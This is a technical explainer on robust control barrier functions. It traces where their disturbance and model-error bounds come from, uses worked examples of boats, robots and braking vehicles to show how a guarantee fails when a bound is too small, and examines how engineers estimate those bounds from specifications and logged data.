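# Where the uncertainty bounds in robust barrier guarantees come from, and whether the guarantees hold

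## What a robust barrier guarantee says and which numbers it assumes

A control barrier function is a mathematical tool for keeping a machine inside a set of states that its designer counts as safe. Engineers use it for robots, cars and aircraft, usually as the core of a safety filter, which is a program between the machine's main controller and its motors that changes commands only as much as needed to keep the machine in the safe set. The filter relies on a theorem that the machine never leaves the safe set if the filter enforces a certain inequality at every moment. Engineers can therefore establish safety without simulating every possible future.

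The basic theorem assumes that the equations describe the machine perfectly. Real equations never do, because wind pushes a drone, a floor is slippery, or a learned model incorrectly predicts how sharply a car turns. A robust control barrier function accounts for such errors by tightening the inequality. The amount of tightening depends on numbers the designer supplies, such as the maximum force of the wind. The proof assumes that these numbers are large enough but doesn't show that they are, so the guarantee applies to the real machine only if the assumption is true.

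### State, input and safe set

A machine's state is the list of quantities that, together with future commands, determines what it will do. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small car on a race track as its running example. The car's state x has five entries, two for position and one each for heading, speed and turn rate. The control input u is what the controller can choose at each instant, here a linear acceleration between −1 and 1 m/s² and an angular acceleration. The dynamics are the equation ẋ = f(x, u), which gives the rate of change of the state for every state and input.

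The designer's rules for the car (stay on the track, keep the speed between 0.1 and 1.5 m/s) define a constraint set. The safe set is smaller because it contains only states from which some choice of inputs keeps the car in the safe set forever. A car one centimetre from the edge of the track and heading straight at it at 1.5 m/s obeys every rule, but it is outside the safe set because no permitted acceleration will keep it on the track. A set is forward invariant under a particular controller if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it under that controller.

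The barrier function h is a function of the state that is nonnegative exactly on the safe set and, in the usual case, zero on its edge. Checking invariance directly would mean examining infinitely many trajectories. Under Nagumo's theorem, a classical result that Wang and colleagues take as their starting point, it is enough to check the edge. At every state where h = 0, some input must make the rate of change of h at least zero. That rate is the inner product ⟨∇h(x), f(x, u)⟩, where the gradient ∇h(x) points in the direction in which h grows fastest and has that growth rate as its length.

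A controller that waits until the edge and then overrides everything would satisfy Nagumo's condition, but Wang and colleagues note that such switching can make the machine chatter and jerk. A barrier function spreads the condition over the whole safe set. The nominal barrier condition is

⟨∇h(x), f(x, u)⟩ ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is a continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh for some positive γ. Deep inside the safe set h may fall quickly; near the edge it may fall only slowly, and on the edge it may not fall at all. The filter solves a small optimisation problem at each control cycle: among the inputs that satisfy the inequality, it picks the one closest to the proposed command. Van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, state the filter in this form, together with the theorem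 that any sufficiently smooth controller obeying the inequality makes the safe set forward invariant.

### The robust condition and its proof

Now let an unknown push d(t) act on the machine, so that ẋ = f(x, u) + d(t). A filter that goes on enforcing the nominal condition still achieves something. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves that for a small enough disturbance a larger set around the safe one attracts nearby states, and that this larger set grows with the disturbance. But the larger set contains unsafe states. To keep the original set, the designer supplies a disturbance bound δ, a number that the length of d(t) is assumed never to exceed, and tightens the condition to

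⟨∇h(x), f(x, u)⟩ − ‖∇h(x)‖·δ ≥ −α(h(x)).

The subtracted term is the robustness margin. Suppose a boat is h metres from a quay, the helmsman chooses its speed through the water, and the disturbance is a current of at most δ = 0.1 m/s. The gradient of a distance has length one, so the margin is 0.1 m/s. With α(h) = h, the nominal condition lets a boat half a metre away approach at up to 0.5 m/s, and the robust condition lets it approach at up to 0.4 m/s. Under the robust condition, the boat must stop approaching at a tenth of a metre, and at the quay it must steer away at 0.1 m/s to cancel the worst current the designer allowed for.

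The proof takes five steps. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, write it out for α(h) = γh:

1. By the chain rule, the true rate of change of h is ⟨∇h, f(x, u)⟩ + ⟨∇h, d⟩.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is never below minus the product of the two lengths, so ⟨∇h, d⟩ ≥ −‖∇h‖·‖d‖.
3. Since ‖d‖ ≤ δ, it follows that ⟨∇h, d⟩ ≥ −‖∇h‖·δ. **This line uses the disturbance bound.**
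4. Adding the robust condition gives a true rate of change of at least −γh.
5. Hence e^(γt)·h(x(t)) never decreases, so h(x(t)) ≥ e^(−γt)·h(x(0)). A state that starts with h ≥ 0 keeps h ≥ 0.

Steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 are calculus and algebra, and only step 3 uses a fact about the wind, the current or the floor. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues make this argument for model error, the difference ε(x, u) between the true dynamics and the model f̂(x, u) that the filter uses. Their version differs only in notation, with ε in place of d and a model-error bound r in place of δ.

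The proof also requires h to have a continuous gradient, the controller to be continuous, and the safe set to be closed and bounded so that the trajectory exists for the whole period. A designer can check these conditions on paper. Some input within the machine's limits must also satisfy the tightened inequality, so the designer cannot make δ arbitrarily large. If the boat's top speed is 0.3 m/s and the designer allows for a current of 0.4 m/s, no permitted command satisfies the inequality at the quay.

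### The same condition in discrete time

Digital controllers act in steps, and many recent results use a version of the condition made for steps. The filter has a model that predicts the next state f̂(x_t, u_t) from the current state and input. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, require

h(f̂(x_t, u_t)) − c ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x_t),

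with γ between 0 and 1 and a robustness margin c ≥ 0. Take the boat at 10 metres, with γ = 0.2 and c = 0.5. Without the margin the predicted next distance must be at least 8 metres; with it, at least 8.5. If the boat then ends up no more than half a metre closer than predicted, its true distance is still at least 8.

Trakas and colleagues define the barrier loss as the amount by which the true h falls below the predicted h, or zero if it does not fall below. They deduce that if the loss is at most c, the true next value of h is at least (1 − γ) times the present value. If this holds at every step, h stays nonnegative.

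The margin ‖∇h‖·δ has no direct counterpart here, because the state jumps in one step and the gradient at the starting point does not determine how much h changes over a jump. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore use a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much a function's value can change per unit change in its input. If L_h is such a limit for h, and the prediction misses the true next state by at most r, then h falls short of its predicted value by at most L_h·r, so c = L_h·r is a sufficient margin. Bounding the barrier loss directly requires one number instead of both L_h and r, and the controller can compute each loss as soon as the step is over. However, that bound applies only to one particular h, so a designer who changes the safe set needs a new one.

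A designer can also supply a set instead of a number. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) adds a disturbance w to each predicted state and requires the barrier inequality for every w in a given set W. The guarantee then needs no Lipschitz constant, but the assumption that the true disturbance stays in W replaces the earlier assumption about δ.

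### The numbers the designer supplies

| Number | What it limits | What it does in the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance bound | The size of the outside push at any moment | Sets the margin ‖∇h‖·δ |
| Bound on the disturbance's rate of change | How quickly the push can change | Lets the filter rely on a recent estimate of the push |
| Model-error bound | The gap between true and modelled dynamics over the states and inputs in use | Takes the place of δ in step 3 of the proof |
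| Lipschitz constant of the barrier function | How far h can fall per unit of error in the state | Converts an error in the state into a margin on h |
| Lipschitz constant of the dynamics | How fast two neighbouring trajectories can separate | Carries a present error forward over a prediction |
| Lipschitz constant of the model error | How much the model error can differ between two states | Extends a bound at one state to a whole region |

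Robust backup barrier functions use several of these numbers. Finding a safe set is hard when the inputs have limits, so a backup method constructs one while the machine runs. At each moment it simulates an emergency manoeuvre, such as full braking, over the next T seconds. The present state counts as safe if the simulated path stays within the constraints and ends in a small region where the emergency controller can hold the machine indefinitely. A disturbance makes the true path stray from the simulated one. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues, 2024) surrounds the simulated path with a tube of growing radius and requires the whole tube to be safe. The 2026 paper keeps the tube but centres it on a path that includes a running estimate of the disturbance.

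The tightening works as follows. At τ seconds into the simulated manoeuvre, h must be at least L_h·δ_max(τ) where before it had only to be at least zero. Here δ_max(τ) is a bound on the distance between the true and the simulated path. One general formula for it, which comes from the Grönwall inequality, is

δ_max(τ) = (δ_v/L² + ē/L)·(e^(Lτ) − 1) − (δ_v/L)·τ,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics under the emergency controller, δ_v bounds the disturbance's rate of change, and ē bounds the present error of the estimate. With the simple observer that the paper uses as an example, ē starts at the disturbance bound δ_d and settles towards δ_v divided by the observer's gain. So the guarantee leans on δ_d at the start and on δ_v for as long as the machine runs.

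Because of the exponential, a larger L widens the tube quickly. In the paper's first case study, a cart with acceleration limited to ±1 must not cross a line, and the supplied bounds are δ_d = 0.08 and δ_v = 0.016. For this cart under full braking, L equals 1. With these values at the start of the run, the formula gives a tube radius of about 0.15 after one unit of simulated time, 0.58 after two and 1.78 after three. A steady push of 0.08 on the velocity would displace the cart by only 0.16 after two units, so the general formula is loose here. According to the paper, tighter formulas exist for particular systems. In the simulations, the method that ignored the disturbance let the cart cross the line, while the method with the estimator kept it safe and allowed higher speeds than the 2024 version. But the simulated disturbance was a sine wave with an amplitude of exactly 0.08, so these runs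 illustrate the theorem and could not have exposed a wrong bound.

Lipschitz constants are also used when a controller changes. To carry a guarantee from one controller to the next, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume five: two for the true dynamics (with respect to state and input), two for the model (with respect to state and input), and one for the controller. The paper otherwise treats the true dynamics as unknown. The constant they compute from these five grows exponentially with the length of the run, as the tube does.

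### "Known" as a numbered assumption

Published theorems include these numbers among their assumptions. Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan (2022), in *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning Using Disturbance-Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions*, add a safety filter to a robot that learns by trial and error. An unknown function d(x) describes what their model of the robot leaves out. Under Assumption 1, a constant l_d limits how fast d can change from state to state, a constant b_d limits its size at the origin, and "the constants l_d and b_d are known."

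The assumption that d has such constants is mild, since any function with a continuous gradient has them on a closed and bounded region of ordinary shape. The paper also assumes that they are known, which is a much stronger assumption because the figures in the filter's code must be at least as large as the true ones. Everything later in the paper depends on these figures. Since d(x) can differ from d(0) by at most l_d·‖x‖, the size of d never exceeds θ = l_d·max‖x‖ + b_d. This θ is the error bound until the disturbance observer makes its first estimate. After that, a smaller bound applies, which also grows with l_d and b_d but shrinks towards zero as the observer samples faster. The filter multiplies the current bound by the length of the relevant gradient and subtracts the product, as in the robust condition above.

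Cheng and colleagues call the assumption fairly standard. They also remark that their error bound is often quite conservative. They conclude that a practitioner might replace it with a tighter one found by simulating a few chosen versions of d, and that the original bound most likely still holds if the true d breaks the assumed constants to some extent. Each conclusion is reasonable on its own, though neither is proven. But both rely on the bound being loose, so a practitioner who has tightened it by simulation can no longer count on its looseness to compensate for a wrong constant.

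In the backup barrier paper, Assumption 1 is again that the disturbance and its rate of change never exceed "known" bounds, δ_d and δ_v. Van Wijk and colleagues (2026) justify it by saying that some knowledge of the disturbance can be expected, and that both bounds can be computed from simulation or test data. The theorem needs the largest disturbance that will ever occur, but a test record gives only the largest that occurred during the test. Even the method of Trakas and colleagues, which finds margins from data, starts from a "known margin" c_max that is already large enough and searches for smaller ones.

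### How strong the guarantee is

The guarantees discussed so far are worst-case guarantees, meaning that the state stays in the safe set under every disturbance within the bound. *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a robust barrier function as a certificate of robust control invariance, which means that suitable inputs can keep the state in the set under any allowed disturbance. Such a guarantee does not include a failure rate, and it holds for as long as the disturbance stays within the bound.

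Other guarantees hold with a stated probability. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues begin with conformal prediction. In this method, an engineer runs the machine many times, records the largest model error in each run, and uses a high-ranking value from that list as the bound. With 200 runs and a failure allowance of ten per cent, the bound is the 181st smallest value. If the next run is made under the same conditions with the same controller, and that controller enforces the barrier condition with this bound, the machine stays safe throughout the run with a probability of at least 90 per cent.

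What the probability ranges over makes a practical difference. In this setting the dynamics are deterministic and all the chance lies in the starting state, so a machine that leaves the safe set from one starting state will do so every time it starts there. Trakas and colleagues instead limit the probability, at each step, that the barrier condition fails. A limit of one per cent per step sounds stricter than ten per cent per run, but over 100 independent steps it permits a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure. (A single failure means that h fell faster than allowed, which need not take the state out of the safe set.)

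A guarantee that holds only on average over time is weaker still. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals*, adjust their error interval as the machine runs, widening it after a miss (when the true value falls outside it) and narrowing it otherwise. They prove that the probability of the interval containing the true value, averaged over all steps, approaches a target such as 95 per cent as the run gets longer. A run of 1,000 steps meets that target even if the first 950 have no misses and the last 50 are all misses. Their simulated robot takes a step every 0.02 seconds, so those 50 misses would last a full second. The paper refers to high-probability safety, but its proposition does not limit the chance of a miss when the robot is next to an obstacle. The method makes no assumption about how the noise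 is distributed. In 100 simulated runs with each of three kinds of noise, the robot always reached its goal safely, while the controller without the adjustment never did.

Under the worst-case guarantee, of which the other two are variations, the state stays in the safe set at every moment if it starts there, the filter enforces the tightened condition, and the disturbance and the model error stay within their bounds at every moment. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that the bound on the model error needs to hold only along the path that the machine actually takes. But nobody knows that path in advance, and it depends in part on the margin chosen. If a bound turns out to be false, the theorem is still correct but no longer applies to the machine, and the proof gives no reason to expect the state either to stay in the safe set or to leave it.

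## What happens when a bound is too small

When a disturbance exceeds the bound in the filter's code, the filter still finds an input that satisfies the tightened inequality at every control cycle, even though the machine may be leaving the safe set. How far outside the set it goes depends mainly on how much more force its motors or brakes can apply.

### Why the filter gives no warning

The boat in the discrete-time example is 10 metres from the quay, with γ = 0.2 and a margin of c = 0.5. The filter checks its inequality using only the measured position, the model and values chosen by the designer, not the current acting on the boat at that moment.

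Suppose the current carries the boat 1.5 metres closer to the quay than predicted at each step, three times the margin, and the helmsman always asks for the fastest approach the filter permits. The filter picks a command with a predicted distance of 8.5 metres, but the boat ends up at 7. From there, the filter requires a predicted distance of at least 6.1 metres and picks a command that meets this requirement, but the boat ends up at 4.6. The next two distances are 2.7 and 1.1 metres, and the boat hits the quay on the fifth step, even though the computed inequality held every time.

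The error was detectable after the first step, when the prediction was 8.5 metres and the measurement was 7. An ordinary filter discards the old prediction and starts from the new position, so it never compares the two. A second program could compare them, but it would detect an exceedance (a true value larger than the assumed bound) only after it had happened.

If the position measurement is also wrong, the controller computes the wrong value of h. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, simulated a wheeled robot in a corridor and gave its controller estimates that placed it further inside the safe set than it was. With an ordinary barrier function, the robot left the safe set at estimation errors as small as 0.1.

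*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor et al., 2022) describes a filter built to keep a heavy truck at a safe distance from a vehicle braking hard in front of it. The filter worked in simulation but consistently failed on the real truck. It had no margin for disturbances, so its bound was in effect zero. The team found the cause by comparing the truck's commanded and actual acceleration. The truck responded late, and the two differed by up to about 4 m/s². When the team added the recorded difference to the simulation, the simulated truck failed too.

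### A robot pushed towards a wall

To see how far a robot can cross a safety boundary when the bound is too small, let x be its distance from a wall, with ẋ = u + d and h = x. The designer assumes that the size of the push d never exceeds δ, but it can reach D. Since the gradient of h has length one, the robust condition with α(h) = αh is u − δ ≥ −αx.

In the worst case the main controller keeps asking to drive at the wall, so the filter applies the lowest velocity it permits, u = δ − αx, and the push acts towards the wall at full strength, d = −D. Then

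ẋ = −αx − (D − δ),

and the solution is

x(t) = (x(0) + (D − δ)/α)·e^(−αt) − (D − δ)/α.

The exponential term decays, so h falls towards −(D − δ)/α. With δ = 0.1 m/s, D = 0.3 m/s and α = 1 per second, the robot ends up 0.2 metres past the boundary. With α = 5 per second, it ends up 0.04 metres past. The overshoot is proportional to D − δ, the part of the push that the designer left out, so it grows gradually as the bound becomes less accurate.

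A larger α reduces the overshoot, but it also lets the robot approach the wall much faster. One metre from the wall, the filter allows 0.9 m/s with α = 1 and 4.9 m/s with α = 5. If no push acts, the robot must then brake at 0.9 m/s² in the slower case and at 24.5 m/s² in the faster one. This braking requirement is missing from the equation ẋ = u + d, which assumes that the controller can set velocity at will. A larger α also multiplies the effect of sensor noise on the command, and it doesn't offset a constant sensor error. If the robot overestimates its distance from the wall by 5 centimetres, the overshoot grows by 5 centimetres whatever α is.

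For the failure to be gradual, the motors must also have enough spare power. To come to rest beyond the wall, the robot must cancel the push by driving against it at 0.3 m/s. A designer who assumes a push of at most 0.1 m/s has no reason to check that the robot can do this. If the robot's top speed is 0.25 m/s, the push carries it further past the wall at 0.05 m/s for as long as the push lasts.

### A vehicle with no braking in reserve

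Distance alone is not a valid barrier function for a vehicle that can't stop instantly. *Braking within Barriers* (2025) describes this problem for systems with limited inputs in general. The usual remedy is to subtract the stopping distance. Suppose the brakes can deliver 8 m/s² and the designer allows for a loss of δ = 1 m/s² on a wet road, but the true loss is D = 2 m/s². The designer's barrier function is h = x − v²/(2(8 − δ)), where x is the distance to an obstacle and v is the speed.

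When the vehicle reaches the edge of the safe set, it has v²/(2(8 − δ)) metres of road left and the filter commands full braking. The true deceleration is 8 − D, and each metre of braking takes 2(8 − D) off the square of the speed. Therefore

impact speed² = v² − 2(8 − D)·v²/(2(8 − δ)) = v²(D − δ)/(8 − δ).

At 10 m/s the vehicle has 7.1 metres left and needs 8.3 to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 3.8 m/s. At 20 m/s it hits at about 7.6 m/s. The impact speed grows with the square root of the error, so even a small error leads to a disproportionately fast impact. If the designer had underestimated the loss by only 0.1 m/s², the impact speed from 10 m/s would still be 1.2 m/s.

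The formula doesn't contain α because the brakes are already fully on, so making the barrier condition stricter or looser has no effect from that point. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) describes a related simulation in which input limits left the filter's program without a solution. Doubling the barrier gain from 4 to 8 at that moment restored a solution only temporarily. Even a run with maximum braking from the start passed through states that no permitted input could keep safe.

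In the braking example, once h falls below zero, the barrier condition requires more than 8 m/s² and the program has no solution. This is a sign of trouble, but it comes only about one second before the impact, when the driver or computer has no more braking to apply. It also doesn't by itself show that the bound was too small, because a program can lose its solution for other reasons. In a cruise-control example in *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility of Optimal Control Problems Using Control Barrier Functions* (2020), a barrier based on the minimum braking distance conflicted with the control limits.

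Some designs remove even this sign by adding a slack variable, a term that lets the program violate a constraint for a penalty, so that it always returns an input. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that such programs lose the safety guarantee.

A designer can instead keep some force in reserve from the start. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) computes a set that the controller could keep the state inside despite an artificial disturbance, and uses a shrunken copy of it as the safe set. If the state leaves the safe set, the controller can use the force reserved for the artificial disturbance to bring it back. This reserve makes the safe set smaller and the filter more restrictive. If the designer of the braking vehicle counted on only 5 m/s² of deceleration, the vehicle,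 travelling at 10 m/s, would start full braking 10 metres from the obstacle and stop in 8.3 metres.

### Input-to-state safety

Kolathaya and Ames (2018) describe the gradual kind of failure in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*. They call a set input-to-state safe if a slightly larger set, which grows with the disturbance, is forward invariant. This means that if the disturbance never exceeds d, the state stays where h(x) ≥ −φ(d), for some strictly increasing function φ with φ(0) = 0. When α(h) = αh, the enlargement is the largest uncompensated loss in the rate of change of h, divided by α. For the robot at the wall, that loss is D − δ.

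Not every safe controller has this property. Kolathaya and Ames give the system ẋ = −x + x²u with the safe set x ≤ 2. The controller u = 0 is safe because x then shrinks towards zero. But if a constant disturbance of 1 is added to the input when x = 2, x starts growing at a rate of 2, accelerates, and goes to infinity within 0.7 seconds. With the controller u = −x², x never exceeds 2 + d²/4 under a constant disturbance d, which is 2.25 when d = 1.

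The standard margin ‖∇h‖·δ does not prevent this runaway. In the same system with α(h) = h, if the main controller always commands the limit and the true disturbance exceeds δ by more than 1/8, x grows without end even with unlimited input. Nanayakkara and colleagues explain the difference in general terms for disturbances that add to the input. Let y be the most that one unit of input can change the rate of h. A margin proportional to y protects the original set as long as the disturbance stays within the assumed bound, but for larger disturbances it generally gives no enlarged set in which the state must stay. A margin proportional to y² gives such a set for disturbances of any size but generally doesn't protect the original one.

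They therefore add the two to get the margin γ₁y + γ₂y². The original set is then invariant for disturbances up to γ₁. For a larger disturbance d, and with α(h) = αh, h stays above −(d − γ₁)²/(4αγ₂). The engineer can run this filter without a disturbance bound, but needs one to calculate how far the state might stray. Large values of γ₁ and γ₂ also make the filter conservative. In the corridor simulation with both set to 2 and an estimation error of 0.1, the robot stayed near the middle and did not follow its path.

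These results still assume that the disturbance enters through the inputs, so they apply to a braking error but not to a sideways gust on a car. The larger set must also be tolerable, which it isn't if it extends 0.2 metres past a wall. Kolathaya and Ames call the version for unlimited disturbances less interesting, because a large disturbance puts the state far into the unsafe region.

The theorem that Alan and colleagues use also lets the input take any value. *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints* (Li, Chen and Dimarogonas, 2026) works out how much input the filter needs to have available. At each state, the margin must not be larger than the most by which the permitted inputs can exceed the nominal barrier condition. For the robot at distance x from the wall, the margin can be at most αx plus the robot's top speed, which at the wall is just its top speed. If the motors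 cannot meet even the nominal condition, no choice of margin helps. In one of the paper's simulations, the disturbance reached 3 and the input limit was 15, but some margin settings from earlier work required inputs beyond that limit.

Spiller, Isbono and Schitz (2025), in *Feasibility of multiple robust control barrier functions for bounding box constraints*, note that a machine with enough control authority can enforce one robust constraint under disturbance, but that several together do not in general have a solution. When a correct bound leaves no permitted input, a designer may be tempted to enter a smaller one. Nanayakkara and colleagues discuss doing this with an earlier method of handling sensor errors, and note that the method then gives no robustness guarantee. In their example, a state that started slightly outside the safe set grew without limit under the earlier method once the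 error was large enough, but stayed bounded under their own controller.

### Whether a false bound makes a machine unsafe

If the bound is false, the theorem doesn't apply to the machine and the guarantee is void, but the machine isn't necessarily unsafe. For an accident to happen, the disturbance also has to act in a harmful direction, for long enough, while the machine is in a place where that can cause harm.

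Suppose the push on the robot at the wall swings smoothly between 0.3 m/s towards the wall and 0.3 m/s away from it once every two seconds, with δ = 0.1 and α = 1 as before. The push exceeds its assumed bound most of the time, and the main controller still commands the robot to drive into the wall. Yet solving the equation shows that a robot starting a metre away never gets closer to the wall than about 9 millimetres. If the push swings once every four seconds instead, the robot goes 6 centimetres past the wall. The push is the same size in both cases, so an engineer can't tell whether the robot will cross the wall just from knowing that the bound is false.

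The outcomes of the truck experiments differed from the worst case in a similar way. Alan and colleagues set the disturbance bound at 4.5 m/s², slightly more than the largest difference they had measured, and tested nine settings of an input-to-state safe filter with three runs each. Two parameters set the margin. A smaller ε₀ increases it, and a positive λ reduces it when the truck has plenty of room. Here h is the distance in metres beyond the required gap.

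| ε₀ | λ | Lowest h the theory allows | Lowest h measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −40.50 | 22.09 |
| 4 | 0 | −202.50 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 0 | −253.13 | −0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −4.38 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.80 | −1.27 |

None of the nine settings guaranteed that the truck would keep the required gap, but in five of them it did. The setting with ε₀ = 0.5 and λ = 0.5 had the best guarantee but the worst measured result. The guarantees were weak but not void, and the worst-case figures predicted the truck's behaviour poorly. The cautious setting with ε₀ = 0.8 and λ = 0 made the truck follow about 25 metres further back than intended.

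The guarantee in Li and colleagues' cruise-control simulation appears to be void, although the simulated car kept its distance and stayed within its braking limits. To show that the filter can find a permitted input in every safe state, they check 2,000 sample states and use Lipschitz constants to cover the states in between. They use a constant of 0.2 for h, but h includes the distance to the car ahead as a plain term, so it changes by one metre for every metre of distance and its Lipschitz constant is at least 1. The argument also needs every safe state to lie within 0.1 of a sample. In the units the paper gives, the region spans 60 metres of distance and 20 m/s for each of two speeds, so covering it would take more than four million samples.

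So a void guarantee is a reason to be less confident in the machine's safety, but it doesn't show that a crash is likely. Only a measured failure rate could show how likely a crash is. A void guarantee is still more concerning than an arbitrary modelling error, because a safety filter changes commands as little as possible and so lets the machine get close to the boundary whenever the main controller steers it that way. With no push at all, the robot in the example comes to rest δ/α from the wall, which is 10 centimetres with α = 1 and 2 centimetres with α = 5. Under the push that reverses every second, the robot with α = 5 goes about 3 centimetres past the wall, while the one with α = 1 stays clear of it. The larger α reduces the worst possible overshoot but makes some overshoot more likely.

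A filter can also hold a machine at the boundary of the safe set. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) describes a simulation in which a filter created two unwanted resting points on the edge of a disk-shaped safe set, one of which attracted trajectories from a region of starting states. A machine resting there has h = 0, so even a small push that the bound doesn't cover can take it out of the safe set. Training the main controller with the filter in place removed the resting points, and the trajectories then ended at the goal inside the disk.

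## How disturbance bounds are chosen

Theorems about robust barrier functions usually assume that the disturbance bound is known, which *Nonconvex Obstacle Avoidance using Efficient Sampling-Based Distance Functions* (2025) describes as standard in robust control. To run the filter, an engineer needs a number for the bound, which usually comes from the machine's specifications, logged data, hardware trials or simulation.

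### Physical limits and specifications

Some bounds follow from a known physical limit. *Robust Control Barrier Functions with Uncertainty Estimation* (Das, Wei and Burdick, 2023) discusses a car that follows another while its filter uses the wrong mass. The error in acceleration is then the commanded force times the error in 1/mass. Suppose the model has a mass of 1,650 kg and the manufacturer permits up to 2,150 kg with passengers and luggage. When the brakes apply 8,000 N, the model predicts a deceleration of 4.85 m/s², but a fully loaded car achieves 3.72 m/s². The bound must therefore be at least 1.13 m/s² at that force, and twice that at twice the force. This calculation requires no road test and covers every permitted load, but it doesn't account for worn brakes or a wet road.

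Engineers also use physical reasoning to decide which disturbances to look for. In *Data-Driven Robust Barrier Functions for Safe, Long-Term Operation*, Emam, Glotfelter and colleagues (2021) worked with small two-wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a remotely accessible laboratory. Each robot takes two commands, a forward speed and a turning rate, and has three measured velocities. Each command's effect on each velocity may contain an error, so there are six unknowns, but one reading gives only three equations. The team therefore assumed that a turning command cannot shift the robot across the floor and that a forward command cannot turn it. This sets three of the unknowns to zero, leaving three to estimate.

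The team calculated the other three by dividing by the commands, so they had to discard readings in which either command was zero. A robot would break the first assumption if it slid while turning on the spot or rolled on after a command to stop, but the discarded readings include the ones that show this most clearly.

### Boxes fitted to logged residuals

A residual is a measured model error. For a robot with the model f(x) + g(x)u, it is the measured velocity minus f(x) + g(x)u. If the command is 0.20 m/s and the robot moves at 0.17 m/s, the residual is −0.03 m/s. Emam and colleagues suggest collecting many residuals and fitting a set around them. In their example of a two-wheeled robot, the set is a box that contains more than 99 per cent of the residuals. The filter only has to check the corners of the box, because the disturbance affects h linearly and so its worst effect is at a corner.

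If the engineer knows that the noise is Gaussian, the paper suggests an interval of two standard deviations on each side of the mean, which covers 95.5 per cent of the values of a single component. With three independent components, all three stay within their intervals only 87 per cent of the time.

The measurements also introduce errors. Cameras measure position, so the engineer has to estimate velocity by dividing the change in position by the time between readings. If each position is accurate to 1 mm and the cameras take 50 readings a second, the change in position can be wrong by 2 mm over 0.02 seconds, which makes the velocity wrong by 0.1 m/s. For a machine whose inputs set its acceleration, the engineer has to differentiate twice, and the same 1 mm leads to errors of up to 10 m/s². A filter that works in steps can compare predicted and measured positions without dividing, but this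 doesn't help much because a push of 0.1 m/s moves the robot only 2 mm in one step, which is no larger than the noise.

Averaging the readings reduces the noise, but it also reduces real peaks. A push of 0.3 m/s that lasts a tenth of a second appears as 0.06 m/s when averaged over half a second. The average also lags behind the command, and a lag of a quarter of a second while the robot accelerates at 0.4 m/s² produces a residual of 0.1 m/s even when the model is perfect. Noise and lag tend to make the bound too large, which reduces performance, while flattened peaks make it too small, which can void the guarantee.

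The margin also depends on how the engineer measures the size of a residual. Suppose the residuals fill a box that extends ±0.1 m/s in both directions of travel and ±0.5 rad/s in turning rate. In the margin ‖∇h‖·δ, δ is the length of the longest residual, √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.52. (This adds metres to radians, so δ changes if the engineer switches to degrees.) If h is the distance to a wall, this margin is 0.52 m/s, while the box gives 0.1 m/s for a wall along one of its axes and 0.14 m/s for a wall at 45 degrees. An ellipsoid with the same proportions as the box, just large enough to contain its corners, gives 0.17 m/s for a wall in any direction. The ball of radius δ, the box and the ellipsoid all contain the same data, but the largest margin is about five times the smallest.

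### How many residuals are enough

If a box holds 99 per cent of the residuals and future residuals have the same distribution, then at 50 readings a second the disturbance leaves the box once every two seconds on average.

Emam and colleagues ran seven robots for half an hour, repeatedly sending each one to the opposite side of a circle so that their paths crossed in the middle. The disturbance intervals came from a regression on earlier data and extended two standard deviations on each side. With these intervals, the robust filter kept the robots apart throughout, while an ordinary filter allowed its first violation after five repetitions. The robots completed 42 crossings with the robust filter and 82 with the ordinary one, partly because three of the robust filter's crossings took unusually long. Emam and colleagues concede that such intervals give only probabilistic guarantees. The experiment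 measured the distance between robots, so it doesn't show how often the disturbance left its interval.

An engineer can instead take the largest of N residuals as the bound. Let q be the value that a single residual exceeds with probability 0.1 per cent. The bound is below q only if all N residuals are below q, which has probability 0.999^N if the residuals are independent. This probability falls to one per cent at N = 4,603. With that many residuals, the engineer can be 99 per cent confident that the disturbance exceeds the bound in at most 0.1 per cent of steps.

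At 50 steps a second, 0.1 per cent is still a high rate. If every step carries that risk, the chance of at least one exceedance in 1,000 independent steps, or 20 seconds, is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 per cent. This is the highest risk consistent with the 0.1 per cent limit. The typical risk is 1,000/5,603, or 18 per cent, because the largest of the 4,603 logged and 1,000 future residuals is equally likely to be any one of them.

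A stronger guarantee requires far more data. The same method needs about 82 million independent residuals, or 19 days of continuous logging, to show with 99 per cent confidence that the chance of any exceedance in an hour is at most one per cent. Sampling faster doesn't shorten the logging time, because the number of steps in an hour increases in proportion to the number of residuals logged.

### Independence and unchanged conditions

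These calculations multiply probabilities, which is valid only if the residuals are independent, and residuals recorded 0.02 seconds apart rarely are. Suppose the wind comes in two-second gusts, each pushing with roughly constant force. The 4,603 residuals take 92 seconds to record, so they cover only 46 gusts. With 46 independent observations, the engineer can rule out only exceedance rates above about ten per cent per gust at the same confidence.

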